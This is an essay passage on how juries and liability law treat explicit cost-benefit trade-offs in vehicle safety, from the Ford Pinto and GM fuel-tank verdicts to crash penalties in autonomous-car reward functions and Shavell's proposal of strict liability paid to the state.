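The Ford Pinto case is the usual example. In 1972 another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and its fuel tank ruptured. The fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. The jury heard that Ford could have made the fuel system safer for a few dollars per car. In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981 and criticised Ford for balancing human lives against profits.

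The best-known document from the Pinto affair is a Ford analysis from 1973. It valued a death at about $200,000 and estimated that an $11 change to each vehicle would cost $137 million in total and bring $49.5 million in benefits. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz explained that Ford had prepared it for the federal regulator, using the regulator's own value of life. The analysis concerned fuel leaks in rollovers across all American cars and light trucks. The Grimshaw jury never saw it, but it still became a symbol of corporate indifference.

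In a 1999 case against General Motors, a speeding drunk driver had hit a GM car from behind, and the car's occupants were severely burned. Marchant and Bazzi report that GM had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. The jury saw a 1973 memo in which a young engineer used cost-benefit analysis to argue against such improvements, although there was no evidence that GM ever relied on it. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, including $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

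Experiments suggest that these reactions extend beyond a few juries. Marchant and Bazzi describe research by the economist Kip Viscusi, in which mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded more, when a company had done a cost-benefit analysis. They awarded even more when the company had used a higher value of life, although a higher value favours more safety. This may be because the higher figure gave jurors a larger number to start from.

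Marchant and Bazzi see only poor options for a manufacturer. It can make every improvement it analyses, which would be unaffordable; stop analysing improvements, which would make its vehicles less safe; or reject some and hope they never matter in a lawsuit.

The purpose of the trade-off may matter to jurors. Ford and GM saved money for themselves, whereas a braking threshold can balance one person's risk of injury against another's. Jurors may find a trade-off between injury risks easier to accept, especially if the company wrote down its reasons at the time. Saving a passenger four minutes is harder to defend when the plaintiff can no longer walk.

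Training rewards could look worse to a jury than any memo. An expert witness could calculate a reward function's indifference point, as Knox and colleagues did, and testify that the company had trained its car to accept a 50 per cent chance of crashing. The company might truthfully reply that a lenient reward can still produce safe driving, but this is unlikely to persuade a jury. Its defence would be stronger if it had raised the crash penalty to a defensible level before training ended.

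### When the price is hidden in a learned policy

A company might hope to avoid such evidence by training its cars to imitate people. Di and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as outcome-based because engineers specify a reward in advance, and imitation learning as behaviour-based because they specify none. A policy trained only by imitation therefore has no reward formula that a lawyer could find.

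An expert could still estimate how the car weighs travel time against crash risk from its choices, for example by simulating it passing a parked van at different levels of risk. If the car accepts a six-second delay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of a crash but not a 1-in-100,000 risk, it is treating a crash as equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 minutes of extra travel time. The company's records would also show which drivers it copied and which test scores it used to approve a release.

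It is unclear whether a jury would be kinder to a company that had never measured the trade-off. Viscusi's results suggest it might be, since the mock jurors punished companies for doing the analysis. But Marchant and Bazzi report that jurors judge uncertain risks severely, and that concealing or ignoring a known problem may be the greatest risk factor for punitive damages. A learned policy makes the trade-off harder to see, but the company is no less responsible for it. A company that does not measure the trade-off also has no good way to know whether its cars drive with reasonable care.

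### Liability as a cost in the objective

In *Amoral Machines* (2017), the legal scholar Bryan Casey predicted that companies would settle such questions based on legal cost, with little regard for moral theory. On this view, a profit-seeking company builds its expected liability into the vehicle's objective, so the law on damages in effect sets the objective's penalty for a crash.

Suppose a serious crash causes $10 million of harm, but the company expects to pay $5 million after two in five such crashes and nothing after the rest. Its expected liability is $2 million per crash. If it values passengers' time at $20 an hour, the crash penalty is 6 million minutes instead of the 30 million that would reflect the full harm. The company would still choose the careful plan. If only one crash in five led to a payment, the penalty would fall to 3 million minutes and the company would choose the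 fast plan.

Casey's prediction is plausible, although lawsuits are only one consequence of a crash. Cruise also lost its California permits after the San Francisco crash. Expected liability is a poor guide to how vehicles ought to drive. Compensation often depends on the victim's lost earnings, so a car that minimised expected liability might take more risks around people who earn less. It would also take too little care to avoid crashes that would be blamed on someone else.

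Full compensation for every victim would not entirely solve the problem. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a future in which all vehicles drive themselves and every crash involves two of them. Suppose A's car and B's car collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under strict liability, each owner has to pay for the harm to the other, whoever was at fault:

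| Rule | A's own loss | A pays B | B pays A | A pays the state | A's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Ordinary strict liability | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | 0 | 0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The owners' payments to each other cancel out, so ordinary strict liability leaves each with the same cost as no liability. Suppose a safety feature costs $300 and reduces the chance of such a crash by one percentage point. It prevents $500 of expected loss, but the buyer saves only $250 and so has no financial reason to pay for it. Strict liability for manufacturers gives the same result, because they pass the cost on to passengers, who then receive compensation for their own losses.

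If manufacturers are liable to people in other vehicles only when their own vehicles fall below the required safety standard, they will meet that standard. But people will still travel too much, because each traveler bears only half the cost of a crash. This is a general weakness of negligence law, since courts examine how someone drove far more often than whether the trip was worth making.

Shavell proposes that owners or manufacturers pay damages to the state instead of to each other. Each side then bears the full $50,000, so the $300 safety feature is worth buying. The argument does not apply in the same way to pedestrians. A pedestrian seldom does much harm to a car, so they owe no equal payment that would cancel the company's liability. The argument is also weaker when one robotaxi company owns both cars and has to cover both losses.

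A drawback of the remedy is that victims would receive nothing from the other side and would have to rely on their own insurance. Both owners would also save $25,000 by not reporting the crash, although the vehicles' records would make it difficult to hide.
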